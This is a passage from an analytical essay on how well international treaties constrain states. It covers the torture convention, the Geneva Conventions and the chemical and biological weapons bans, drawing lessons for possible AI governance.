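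Other studies compared members with similar non-members. Daniel Hill (2010) matched countries on characteristics that predict ratification and still found worse practice among members of the torture convention, but better practice among members of the convention on women's rights. Yonatan Lupu (2013) used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate its willingness to make commitments. When he compared equally willing states, the torture convention had no clear effect, while membership in the women's convention was again associated with improvement.

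### When the monitors grow stricter

All these studies of torture relied on grades from annual reports, and the reports had changed. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, compared the State Department's sections on torture in Guatemala. In 1991 the section was 562 words long, and researchers graded torture as occurring sometimes. By 2001 it was 3,669 words long, and they graded torture as frequent. Torture may have increased, but the monitors may also have found more of it or applied a stricter standard. The European Court of Human Rights openly raised its standard in 1999, when it said that acts it had once called inhuman treatment could count as torture in future.

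Stricter grading can make a helpful treaty look harmful. As an invented example, suppose 100 countries receive grades for their respect for prisoners in 1990 and again in 2010, with 10 as a perfect grade.

| | Members, 1990 | Others, 1990 | Members, 2010 | Others, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of countries | 10 | 90 | 80 | 20 |
| True respect | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Grade from the reports | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

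Members treat prisoners better than non-members in both years, and both groups improve. But by 2010 the monitors have become so strict that every grade is three points too low. If a researcher pools the two years, members average 3.2 and non-members 3.6, while the true averages are 5.9 and 4.2. Members look worse because most of their grades come from the strict year. Comparing countries only within the same year would avoid the mistake.

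In practice, nobody knows the values in the middle row, so Fariss needed a measure whose standard had not changed. He used five records of extreme events such as genocide, mass killing and political executions. Researchers update these records when new evidence appears, but nobody revises old annual reports. He combined these records with eight sets of grades in a statistical model covering 1949 to 2010.

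The model assumes that each country has a hidden level of respect in each year, *θ*, and that each measure has a threshold, *α*. In a simplified version, the chance that a country gets the worst grade is 1 / (1 + e^(*θ* − *α*)). The correction then works as follows, again with invented numbers:

1. In 1990, 100 similar countries have *θ* = 0. The threshold for a report of frequent torture is 0, so 50 of them get that grade. The threshold for a recorded mass killing is −2, so about 12 have one.
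2. In 2010, 50 countries again get the grade "frequent torture", but only 5 have a mass killing.
3. If neither threshold had moved, the unchanged grades would mean that *θ* was still 0. There should then have been about 12 mass killings again.
4. The model keeps the threshold for mass killings fixed and finds that *θ* = 1 would produce 5 of them.
5. With *θ* = 1 and the old threshold for torture, only 27 countries would have received the worst grade. The model can explain all 50 only if that threshold has risen from 0 to 1.

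Fariss estimated one version with fixed thresholds and another in which the thresholds for the reports could move. The second fitted the data much better and showed conduct improving since the late 1970s. He then tested the link with the Convention against Torture, allowing for democracy, income, population and each country's previous record. Members had worse records than non-members when the thresholds were fixed, but better ones when they could move. That advantage was statistically weak (p < 0.098, where researchers usually want less than 0.05), but the difference between the two results was much clearer (p < 0.004). Fariss said that his models were not designed to show cause and effect, and that governments with better records may simply be more likely to join. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (Fariss 2017) again found that ratifying human-rights treaties was associated with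 better conduct.

David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov challenged the correction in 2018. They replaced the grades for torture and other lesser abuses with random numbers, reran the model, and got the same upward trend. They concluded that the improvement came almost entirely from the decline in mass killings. Fariss replied that they had offered little evidence that standards had stayed the same.

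The examples from Guatemala and the European Court are strong evidence that standards changed. The model's estimate of how much they changed depends on torture and mass killing declining together. If a government stopped killing its opponents but started beating them in ways that leave no marks, the model would overstate the improvement. The old finding that members torture more is therefore unreliable, but Fariss's correction does not prove that the convention reduces torture.

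### Treaties in other fields

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the evidence on treaties of all kinds. Steven Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team spent ten years searching 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. The team then pooled the results of the 82 better ones.

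Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their goals. The team found no measurable effect for treaties on human rights, the environment, security, maritime issues or humanitarian crises. A trade agreement even did better on some social outcomes than treaties written to improve them. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less child labour, while the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more.

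Outside trade and finance, the only design feature the review linked to better results was enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* shows that the team planned to compare enforcement mechanisms before it had the results, so the finding is less likely to have come from searching the data for a pattern.

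But the evidence for this finding is thin. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that enforcement mechanisms existed in nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties, two of the five environmental ones, and none of the other 28. Outside trade and finance, the case for enforcement therefore rests on two environmental treaties. The review could not test whether penalties would improve a human-rights treaty, because it included no human-rights treaty that had them. It also pooled measures of how clearly each effect stood out from chance, not how large it was. And if many of the human-rights studies used the grades that Fariss criticised, pooling the studies would not remove the error in those grades.

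One study of the Convention against Torture found less torture a year after governments signed, and another found more. Across treaties, effects looked larger when researchers measured them from signature rather than ratification. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the later legal steps do.

They also warn that treaties without enforcement may do unintended harm. For example, a government under pressure over one abuse might turn to another that outsiders watch less closely. In 2021, Anton Strezhnev, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons re-examined two prominent findings of this kind and judged the evidence for both weak.

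### Courts, voters and campaigners

Without penalties from other states, a human-rights treaty depends on people inside the country to enforce it. Israel ratified the Convention against Torture in 1991. Israeli campaigners took the security service to court over its interrogation methods, and in 1999 the Supreme Court banned several of them, including violent shaking. The judges relied mainly on Israeli law and left open the possibility that an interrogator could plead necessity, which the convention does not allow. The treaty may have strengthened the campaigners' case, but they still needed independent judges and a government that would obey their rulings.

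International complaints also depend on a government's willingness to act. *Human Rights Treaties Are an Important Part of the "International Health Instrumentariam"* describes a case that began in 1977, when an Indigenous woman in Canada complained to the committee for the covenant on civil and political rights that she had lost her legal status by marrying a non-Indigenous man. The committee found against Canada, which then changed its law.

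Even good courts need evidence. In another 2013 study, Lupu found that the same covenant improved respect for free speech, assembly and religion, but not protection from torture and killing. Torture can be harder to prove than censorship because the victim's only witnesses may be the police, whereas a newspaper editor can show a judge the order that closed the paper. Campaigners can gather evidence that victims cannot, but OMCT, a network of anti-torture groups, warns that people who report torture to the UN Committee run serious risks in many countries.

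Elections help only if voters know about the abuse and care about the victims. After the attacks of September 2001, American government lawyers argued that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure. The CIA waterboarded prisoners at secret sites abroad. When the Senate approved the convention years earlier, it had declared that people could not rely on it directly in American courts. After newspapers revealed the abuse, Congress restricted interrogation methods in 2005, and President Obama ended the CIA programme in 2009 after campaigning against torture. By then about seven years had passed, and the prisoners, who were foreigners, had no vote. If an American company released a dangerous AI model, people abroad would likewise be unable to vote for stricter rules, and seven years would be far too long to wait for them.

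In China, all three forms of domestic pressure are weak. China ratified the convention in 1988, but the Communist Party controls the courts and voters cannot remove it. In 2013 police detained the activist Cao Shunli at Beijing airport as she was leaving for human-rights training in Geneva. She became seriously ill in custody and died in March 2014. An AI treaty that relied on domestic enforcement would restrain Chinese developers only as far as the Party wanted.

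## The Geneva Conventions: rules that enemies accept

The laws of war can rely on reciprocity, which means that each side keeps a rule because the other does, and only for as long as it does. An army that kills prisoners has reason to fear for its own captured soldiers. The Convention against Torture has to work without retaliation, because no government would answer torture abroad by torturing its own citizens.

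The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 are the best-known of these laws. They protect wounded soldiers on land, wounded and shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war, and civilians in enemy hands. In 1977, two Additional Protocols added rules on how armies may fight, Protocol I for wars between states and Protocol II for civil wars.

### The core rules

Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are no longer lawful targets. Armies must collect the wounded and treat them by medical need, whichever side they fought on. Captors must feed and house prisoners of war, may not torture them for information, and must release them once the fighting ends. They also may not punish prisoners merely for having fought, which gives a cornered soldier a reason to surrender.

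Protocol I limits attacks through the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Suppose an army wants to destroy a munitions factory next to a school. Distinction allows it to aim at the factory but not at the school. Proportionality forbids the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Precaution requires the commander to check that the building is a munitions factory, and perhaps to bomb at night, when the school is empty. The protocol does not say how many civilian deaths would be excessive, and lawyers judge a commander on what he could reasonably expect beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell from the death toll alone whether he broke the law.

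All four conventions contain the same short article, Common Article 3, which sets minimum rules for civil wars. It bans murder, torture, hostage-taking and sentencing without a fair trial, and it applies to rebels as well as governments. Governments feared in 1949 that the article would give rebels legal recognition, so its last sentence states that it does not change anyone's legal status.

Negotiators cannot foresee every case. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, delegates could not agree whether civilians who took up arms against an occupying army were lawful fighters. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate, proposed a clause to cover whatever the treaty left out. Under the Martens clause, people in such cases remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the "public conscience". An army therefore cannot argue that it may do anything the treaties do not mention. Lawyers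 still dispute whether the clause creates duties of its own. NYU Law's *Int. Humanitarian Law* (2009), a set of course notes, suggests a more modest use, in which courts cite the clause as authority for basing custom on what states do, as shown by their military manuals, rather than on what they say.

Article 36 of Protocol I requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, and only a minority of members have made their procedure public. The United States has not joined the protocol but has reviewed its weapons since 1974. If an AI system keeps learning after its review, the army may end up using something its lawyers never examined. The duty covers only weapons and methods of warfare, so a company can release a frontier model to the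 public without such a review, even if someone could use the model to design a weapon.

### Why almost every state could join

The 1949 conventions have 196 members, three more than the United Nations. One reason so many states have joined is that the rules apply equally to both sides, whoever started the war. Project Syndicate's *war against the laws of war* stresses that the rules restrict methods even in battles for a just cause. A government can therefore promise to treat enemy prisoners well without conceding anything about who is right.

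The rules also leave armies able to win. Before the First World War, some German lawyers went further and argued that military necessity could override the laws of war altogether. Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, cites two early critics of this doctrine. Percy Bordwell warned in 1908 that, if interpreted broadly, it would soon replace the laws of war, and Elihu Root told American lawyers in 1921 that international law would end unless the doctrine was abandoned. After the Second World War, an American military tribunal rejected German generals' plea that necessity justified killing civilians in reprisal during an occupation. Lawyers now generally hold that the rules already allow for military need, so a commander cannot use it to justify breaking them.

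Governments also gain protection for their own people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports that its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, makes this argument when she urges states to uphold the law.

Protocol I took a position on whose cause was just, and this kept some states from joining. In the 1970s many newly independent states wanted the law to recognise struggles like their own, so the protocol treats wars against colonial rule, alien occupation and racist regimes as wars between states. This gives captured guerrillas a better claim to prisoner-of-war status. More than 170 states have joined, including Russia and China, but the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and Turkey have not. In 1987 President Reagan refused to send the protocol to the Senate, calling it fundamentally flawed and objecting that it would protect irregular fighters and terrorists. Its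 tighter limits on bombing may also have put some governments off.

Older traditions contain similar rules, which may have made the conventions easier to accept outside Europe. Muslim historians record that Abu Bakr, the first caliph, told his army not to kill women, children or the old. The Hindu Laws of Manu forbid poisoned weapons and the killing of an enemy who surrenders. Buddhist teaching has fewer rules for battle but says a great deal about restraining the hatred that leads soldiers to cruelty. *Redrafting Perpetual Peace* (Banks, 2016) calls the Islamic law of war as humane as the Western one, and blames both Western and Muslim-majority governments for failing to make sure that people shared and practised common principles. These parallels need some caution, because people looking for them tend to choose the gentler passages. Classical Muslim jurists, for instance, disagreed about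 whether a commander could execute captives.

### Enforcement between enemies

Early treaties on the laws of war made reciprocity explicit. Many applied only if every state in the war had joined them, and an army could answer one breach with another, called a reprisal. Peeler recounts in *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* that negotiators removed these explicit forms of reciprocity after the Second World War. A state must now treat prisoners humanely even if its enemy does not, though soldiers and governments still watch what the other side does.

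The political scientist James Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, uses game theory to explain how this can sustain a rule. Each side must expect the other to keep the rule and must have nothing to gain by breaking it, given how the other will react. A treaty that both have ratified helps create those expectations, because each government has publicly accepted the same limit.

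Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that an army would save 3 units of food and guards, once, by killing its prisoners, but would lose 1 unit to the enemy's retaliation in every later month of the war. If *δ* is the chance that the war continues from each month to the next, the army's expected loss is *δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …, which equals *δ* / (1 − *δ*). That loss is 9 when *δ* = 0.9, so the army does better by keeping the rule, but only 1 when *δ* = 0.5, so it gains by breaking it. A winning side may also be able to shield itself from retaliation, and Morrow expects such a side to commit most of the first breaches that come late in a war.

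Individual soldiers can upset this balance. If one of them shoots a surrendering enemy against orders, the other army cannot easily tell whether he acted alone, and its soldiers may stop taking prisoners. Training and military courts reduce the danger. The Union army issued an early manual on the laws of war in 1863, during the American Civil War, and the Geneva Conventions now oblige members to teach the rules to their forces. Training can restrain a soldier who would break the law on his own, but not a government that orders the breach. Morrow rated a state's compliance as high in about two-thirds of cases where soldiers had acted without orders, and as low or worse in nearly three-fifths of cases where breaches were state policy.

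The ICRC acts as guardian of the conventions. It is a private Swiss organisation, founded in 1863, but the conventions give its delegates the right to visit prisoners of war and speak to them without witnesses. It also passes messages between prisoners and their families. When delegates find abuse, they usually raise it in confidence with the government responsible, because a government that fears publicity may shut them out. That discretion can have terrible consequences. By October 1942 the ICRC's leaders knew that Germany was murdering Jews on a large scale, but they decided against a public appeal. Discretion does not guarantee access either. The ICRC has repeatedly complained that it cannot reach all the prisoners in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

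Members must also search for people suspected of the worst breaches and either try them or hand them over. Trials can be late and selective, as a case Morrow describes shows. In June 1945 American aircraft burned down about a fifth of the Japanese city of Fukuoka. On 15 August, after hearing the emperor announce Japan's surrender, officers there beheaded seventeen captured American airmen. A 1942 Japanese law had made air raids on the country punishable by death. In 1948 an Allied commission convicted Colonel Yoshinao Sato and 24 others and sentenced nine of them to death, but General MacArthur commuted those sentences in 1950. Nobody stood trial for the air raid. The International Criminal Court, which opened in 2002, can act during a war, but it has no police. It issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023, but Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest him when he visited the next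 year.

### Morrow's century of wars

Morrow and his assistants studied the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. They split each war into pairs of enemies and graded how each side treated the other on nine issues: aerial bombing, ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners, declarations of war, and the wounded. The grades combined how serious the breaches were with how often they happened.

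In the 947 cases with usable evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high compliance, 21 per cent low compliance and 6 per cent none. Enemies tended to behave alike, and in more than nine cases out of ten their compliance was no more than one level apart. There were only seven instances in which one side deliberately went on caring for enemy wounded while the other committed frequent major breaches.

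Morrow, in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), reports that reciprocity was stronger when both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty, by 28 to 162 per cent in the 2009 version, depending on the comparison. Full compliance was also somewhat more likely, but violations drew a harsher response. Ratification was associated with better conduct among democracies, but made little difference among other governments beyond strengthening the threat of retaliation. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record, partly because they ran most of the major bombing campaigns and, by Morrow's count, no treaty on bombing was in force.

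Compliance depended even more on the issue than on ratification. The rules on chemical and biological weapons had the best record and those protecting civilians the worst, with those on prisoners only slightly better. Soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders issue it, so a government can keep its promise by keeping the gas locked up, but any armed soldier can kill a civilian or a surrendering enemy. Prisoners' own army may hold enemy prisoners it could retaliate against, while civilians usually have no means of retaliating. The gap is probably smaller than the grades suggest, because Morrow counted states as fully compliant if specialist histories mentioned no use of chemical weapons, even if those states had none to use.

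*Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's later book, reports that about 4 per cent of Western prisoners died in German camps in the Second World War, against 57 per cent of Soviet prisoners, or more than three million people. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaty on prisoners, but the Soviet Union had not. Nazi ideology could also explain the gap, since German leaders planned the war in the east as one of annihilation. But it does not explain why most Jewish soldiers from the British, American and French armies survived German captivity while Germany murdered Jewish civilians across Europe. A likely reason is that Germany feared for its own soldiers held by the Western powers.

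### Civilians and the missing effect

*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) estimated how many civilians each side killed intentionally in wars between states from 1900 to 2003. States that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed no fewer than states that had not, even among democracies and in wars where both sides had joined. Strategy explained the deaths better. States killed more civilians in wars of attrition, in campaigns against guerrillas, in long wars, and when they wanted to conquer. Valentino and colleagues conclude that armies attack civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production.

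The two studies' results are compatible. Morrow graded conduct on many issues, while Valentino and colleagues counted deaths on the issue where he found the worst compliance. A treaty that strengthens both restraint and retaliation may also leave the average death toll unchanged. If it prevents a thousand killings in one war and provokes a thousand in another, a study of average deaths would find no effect, even though the treaty changed conduct in both wars. Still, the results give little reason to expect the law to protect people who cannot hit back.

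Morrow's later book, *Order within Anarchy* (2014), again found that joint ratification strengthened both compliance and reciprocity, and that first breaches tended to come early in a war. Chilton doubts that the theory will explain future wars as well as it explains past ones. Enemies could learn something from a state's ratification when some states refused, but they now learn very little from it because every state has joined the 1949 conventions. He adds that pressing reluctant governments to ratify would make ratification even less informative. Most wars are now civil wars, which neither study covered. *Rebel Groups, International Humanitarian Law, and Civil War Outcomes* (2020) argues that some rebels who spare civilians point to the law when they ask Western governments and international organisations for diplomatic support. This gives them a reason for restraint that does not depend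 on their enemy's conduct.

### The record up to 2026

In June 2026 the ICRC said respect for the laws of war was under "unprecedented strain", in a statement that EIN Presswire's *The operational and humanitarian consequences of disregard for the rules of war* reproduces. Thirty-one Red Cross and Red Crescent workers died by violence in 2025, and the UN counted 1,010 aid workers killed in three years. The statement also warned that AI tools that help choose targets can leave less time to verify them. Global IHL Initiative's *Humanity in war* cites a World Health Organization count of more than 1,600 attacks on health care in 2024. These figures cannot show what share of armies obey the law, because nobody records when a commander decides not to bomb a hospital, and because there are more wars than before. Arab News' *Red Cross chief urges international law respect amid rampant abuses* reports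 more than 130 armed conflicts, the most since the Second World War.

Governments have responded with a campaign for the existing rules, which Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa launched with the ICRC in September 2024 (ICRC, *Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan, South Africa launch a global initiative*, 2024). By November 2026, 127 states had joined, and more than 160 had taken part in its consultations. The resulting guidance includes how armed forces should speak about the enemy and how to keep new technologies from weakening the protection of civilians. Spoljaric told delegates that they needed only the political commitment to apply the rules they had, not stricter ones.

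Jordan was due to host a summit on 7 December 2026, where the organisers planned a political declaration. A UN spokesman said the meeting would not focus on particular wars, according to Khaberni's *غوتيريش يصل الأردن الأحد للمشاركة في مؤتمر دولي*. That probably made it easier for governments to attend, since none would have to defend its own army's conduct there.

### When one breach is too many

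The laws of war can save many lives even though armies often break them. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 commanders each have a 99 per cent chance of sparing their prisoners. On average 99 will, so the rule works well. Now suppose each commander controls a weapon that could start a pandemic, and has the same 99 per cent chance of obeying a rule against using it. The chance that all 100 obey is only about 37 per cent.

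Reciprocity also works only if the victim can retaliate later. If a breach destroys the other side, *δ* in the earlier calculation is zero, and the state that broke the rules expects no loss from retaliation. Even if the victim survives, responding in kind may make matters worse. A government that responded to a rival's unsafe AI model by releasing another would add a second danger. Chilton notes that reciprocity does not easily explain treaties that create public goods, such as a stable climate, which benefit every state whether or not it contributes. Protection from a runaway AI system would also be a public good.

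Most of the Geneva Conventions' rules apply only during armed conflict, so they would usually not cover a company losing control of a model in peacetime or a small group using one to make a virus.

These rules would apply during a war, but governments have resisted letting them govern the most destructive weapons. Britain and France declared when they joined Protocol I that its new rules do not cover nuclear weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war, but that it could not say whether a state might lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. The judges voted on both statements together and split seven to seven, so the court's president decided the result with a casting vote.

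## The bans on chemical and biological weapons: one with inspectors, one without

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of gas and germ weapons, so states could go on making and storing them. Many governments also reserved the right to use them against an enemy that used them first. Trapp (2019) notes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that these reservations largely reduced the protocol to a promise not to use the weapons first.

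Two later treaties banned possession as well. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. Nearly every state has joined both, including the United States, Russia and China. Only the chemical treaty has inspectors, so comparing the two helps show what inspectors add. The comparison is imperfect because the treaties also differ in their dates, the industries they affect and the weapons they ban.

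Governments at first discussed chemical and biological weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately, and the next year President Nixon gave up America's, which his advisers considered slow, unpredictable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had long refused to admit foreign inspectors. Western governments accepted a biological weapons treaty without inspectors, partly because they thought they were giving up little. Many armies still wanted chemical weapons, and a treaty banning them took another two decades.

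### A ban on purposes

Both treaties rely on the general-purpose criterion, which bans dangerous materials according to their purpose and leaves peaceful uses legal. An outright ban would have blocked legitimate work. Waterworks kill bacteria with chlorine, which killed soldiers in the First World War, and researchers need live anthrax to test vaccines. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, protection against gas or law enforcement, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks may therefore store tonnes of chlorine, which would become a chemical weapon if an army put it into bombs.

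Governments can disagree about what a permitted purpose covers. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an opioid gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding more than 800 hostages. More than 120 of them died, nearly all from the gas. Russia could call this law enforcement, and the convention does not specify which chemicals the police may use. It took until 2021 for a majority of members to vote that spraying such drugs is inconsistent with the law-enforcement exception.

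### How inspectors check the chemical industry

Verification of the chemical weapons ban starts with declarations. Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare any chemical weapons it has and the plants that made them. Every year it also reports which civilian plants make or use certain chemicals. Companies supply this information to their governments under national laws.

The convention sorts the most important chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

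| Group | Example | Peaceful use | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Almost none | A country may hold at most one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Plants report it above one tonne a year |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas | Plastics | Plants report it above 30 tonnes a year |
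| Unlisted | Chlorine | Water treatment | Only the general ban on weapons purposes |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which the convention created in The Hague, then checks the declarations. It has about 500 staff. OPCW (2025) budgeted €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, and noted that 32 members were behind with their payments.

Inspectors visit a declared plant, compare its equipment and records with the declaration, and look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. They may take samples. To protect trade secrets, the software on their instruments can hide every substance unrelated to the convention. The budget allowed 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. Roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so at the 2026 rate the average plant would get a visit about once every 24 years, though inspectors go more often to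 the riskier ones.

Routine inspections can catch a company that misuses a declared plant. They are much less useful against a government that builds a secret one, because inspectors only visit declared sites.

### The inspection nobody has requested

The convention provides challenge inspections for secret sites. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member elected Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It can cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons and keep the team outside the site for up to 108 hours after arrival, while inspectors watch the exits.

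No state has ever requested one. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention in its early years but did not ask for an inspection. One reason is that the accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the host then empties the building in those 108 hours and inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the cheat can claim that the OPCW has cleared it. The accused state may also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser's own military sites. The accuser alone takes these risks, while every member benefits from catching the cheat, so each has a reason to leave the request to another member.

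The OPCW cannot make the request itself. Its director-general told the council that his staff cannot start any investigation and that only the member states can take decisive action (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but it becomes less convincing each year that no state requests one.

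### Destroying the declared stockpiles

The convention's greatest success is the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. Eight states had declared stockpiles, and Russia and the United States held most of the weapons. OPCW inspectors stayed at the destruction plants to monitor the work. It finished in July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last declared weapons (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2023).

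Destroying the declared chemical weapons took eleven years longer than the convention allowed. Arms Control Association's *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008) shows that delegates were already worrying about what to do if Russia and the United States missed the final 2012 deadline. Both missed it, mainly because burning or neutralising old munitions safely was slow and expensive. The other members accepted new timetables and imposed no penalty.

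The treaty was only partly responsible for the destruction of chemical weapons. In 1985, Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and destroy most of their weapons. But the convention gave each government evidence that the other was doing so, and it also covered countries outside the bilateral agreement, such as India and Albania.

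### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other states shipped out and destroyed during the civil war. The OPCW, the convention's inspection body, verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

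The declaration was false, however. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that Syria named 26 sites linked to chemical weapons, while more than 100 others may have been involved. Inspectors found gaps and inconsistent figures from 2014 onwards, but could not make President Bashar al-Assad's government reveal what was missing. By May 2026, they had resolved only seven of the 26 issues they had raised.

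The attacks also continued. In April 2018, a government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020). Syria and Russia denied responsibility.

At first the OPCW could only establish whether someone had used chemical weapons. A joint investigation with the United Nations was responsible for naming the culprits until Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in 2017. The next year members of the convention voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself name culprits in Syria. In 2020 its new team reported reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes this as the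 first time the OPCW's staff had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons.

The Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and Syria missed the deadline. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first such penalty in the organisation's history. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the measure largely symbolic. The United States, Britain and France struck Syrian targets with missiles after the Douma attack, but they acted outside the convention, which leaves the use of force to the Security Council.

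Inspectors found much more after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government handed over boxes of documents and opened suspected sites, where inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026. The army is also investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that the council restored Syria's vote that July to reward its cooperation. The original decision had required Syria to complete its declaration first, but members had since allowed the council to act on partial progress. Finding this much depended on a change of government, which inspectors had no power to bring about.

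### Nerve agents and tear gas

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents designed in the Soviet Union. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after contact with a discarded bottle of it. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

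Britain asked the OPCW for technical help. The organisation took its own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. This made it harder to dismiss the British case as invented. But the OPCW did not say who had carried out the attack, and it could not search Russian laboratories without a challenge inspection. Members later added Novichoks to Schedule 1, the first change they had ever made to the lists.

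In 2020 OPCW laboratories tested samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who was in Germany recovering from poisoning. They found a nerve agent that resembled the listed Novichoks but was not on any schedule. The general-purpose criterion still banned its use as a poison, so a chemist could not escape the ban by altering a molecule. In 2021, 45 members sent Russia formal questions about the poisoning, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

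Britain made further accusations in November 2026, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. It blamed Russia for Navalny's poisoning, said it was highly likely that another toxin, epibatidine, killed him in 2024, and accused Russian soldiers of using riot-control agents against Ukrainian troops. The convention allows police to use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. Ukraine had just published its own investigation, and Britain asked members to support the OPCW in identifying those responsible as the next step.

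Trapp, who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, judged that its methods for handling breaches had worked well until Syria. Earlier problems included late paperwork and missing national laws, which officials could settle with advice and deadlines. A government that deliberately used chemical weapons and had powerful allies was much harder to deal with, and disputes over Syria and Salisbury split the members.

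### The biological treaty and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its permanent support unit opened in 2007 with three staff and now has four, who organise meetings and collect the annual reports that members exchange about their laboratories. Only about half the members send one. A state that suspects a breach can ask other members for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation. In 2022, Russia became the first state to use this complaint procedure when it alleged that the United States was running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against.

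The Soviet Union committed the worst known breach of the convention. It helped to write the convention and ratified it in 1975, while building the largest biological weapons programme in history. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that also made medicines. Some estimates put the whole programme's workforce as high as 60,000. Scientists prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, one factory in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax if mobilised for war.

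One warning sign came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no way to inspect the plant. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

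Inspectors might have caught the Soviet programme earlier. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts had cleaned up and gave evasive answers, but the experts saw enough, including a chamber for testing explosives, to conclude that the work was military. But they knew where to look because Pasechnik had told them. Inspectors who chose sites from a Soviet declaration might have spent years visiting real vaccine factories.

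### From the rejected protocol to the talks of 2026

From 1995, members of the biological weapons treaty negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and an organisation in The Hague. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages, which the United States rejected that July. American officials argued that the visits would expose the secrets of American biodefence and drug companies without catching a determined cheat, because equipment for making germ weapons looks like ordinary laboratory equipment. Supporters replied that visits could make cheating riskier even if they were not certain to catch it. Without the United States, the other members gave up, and for two decades they avoided negotiating on verification.

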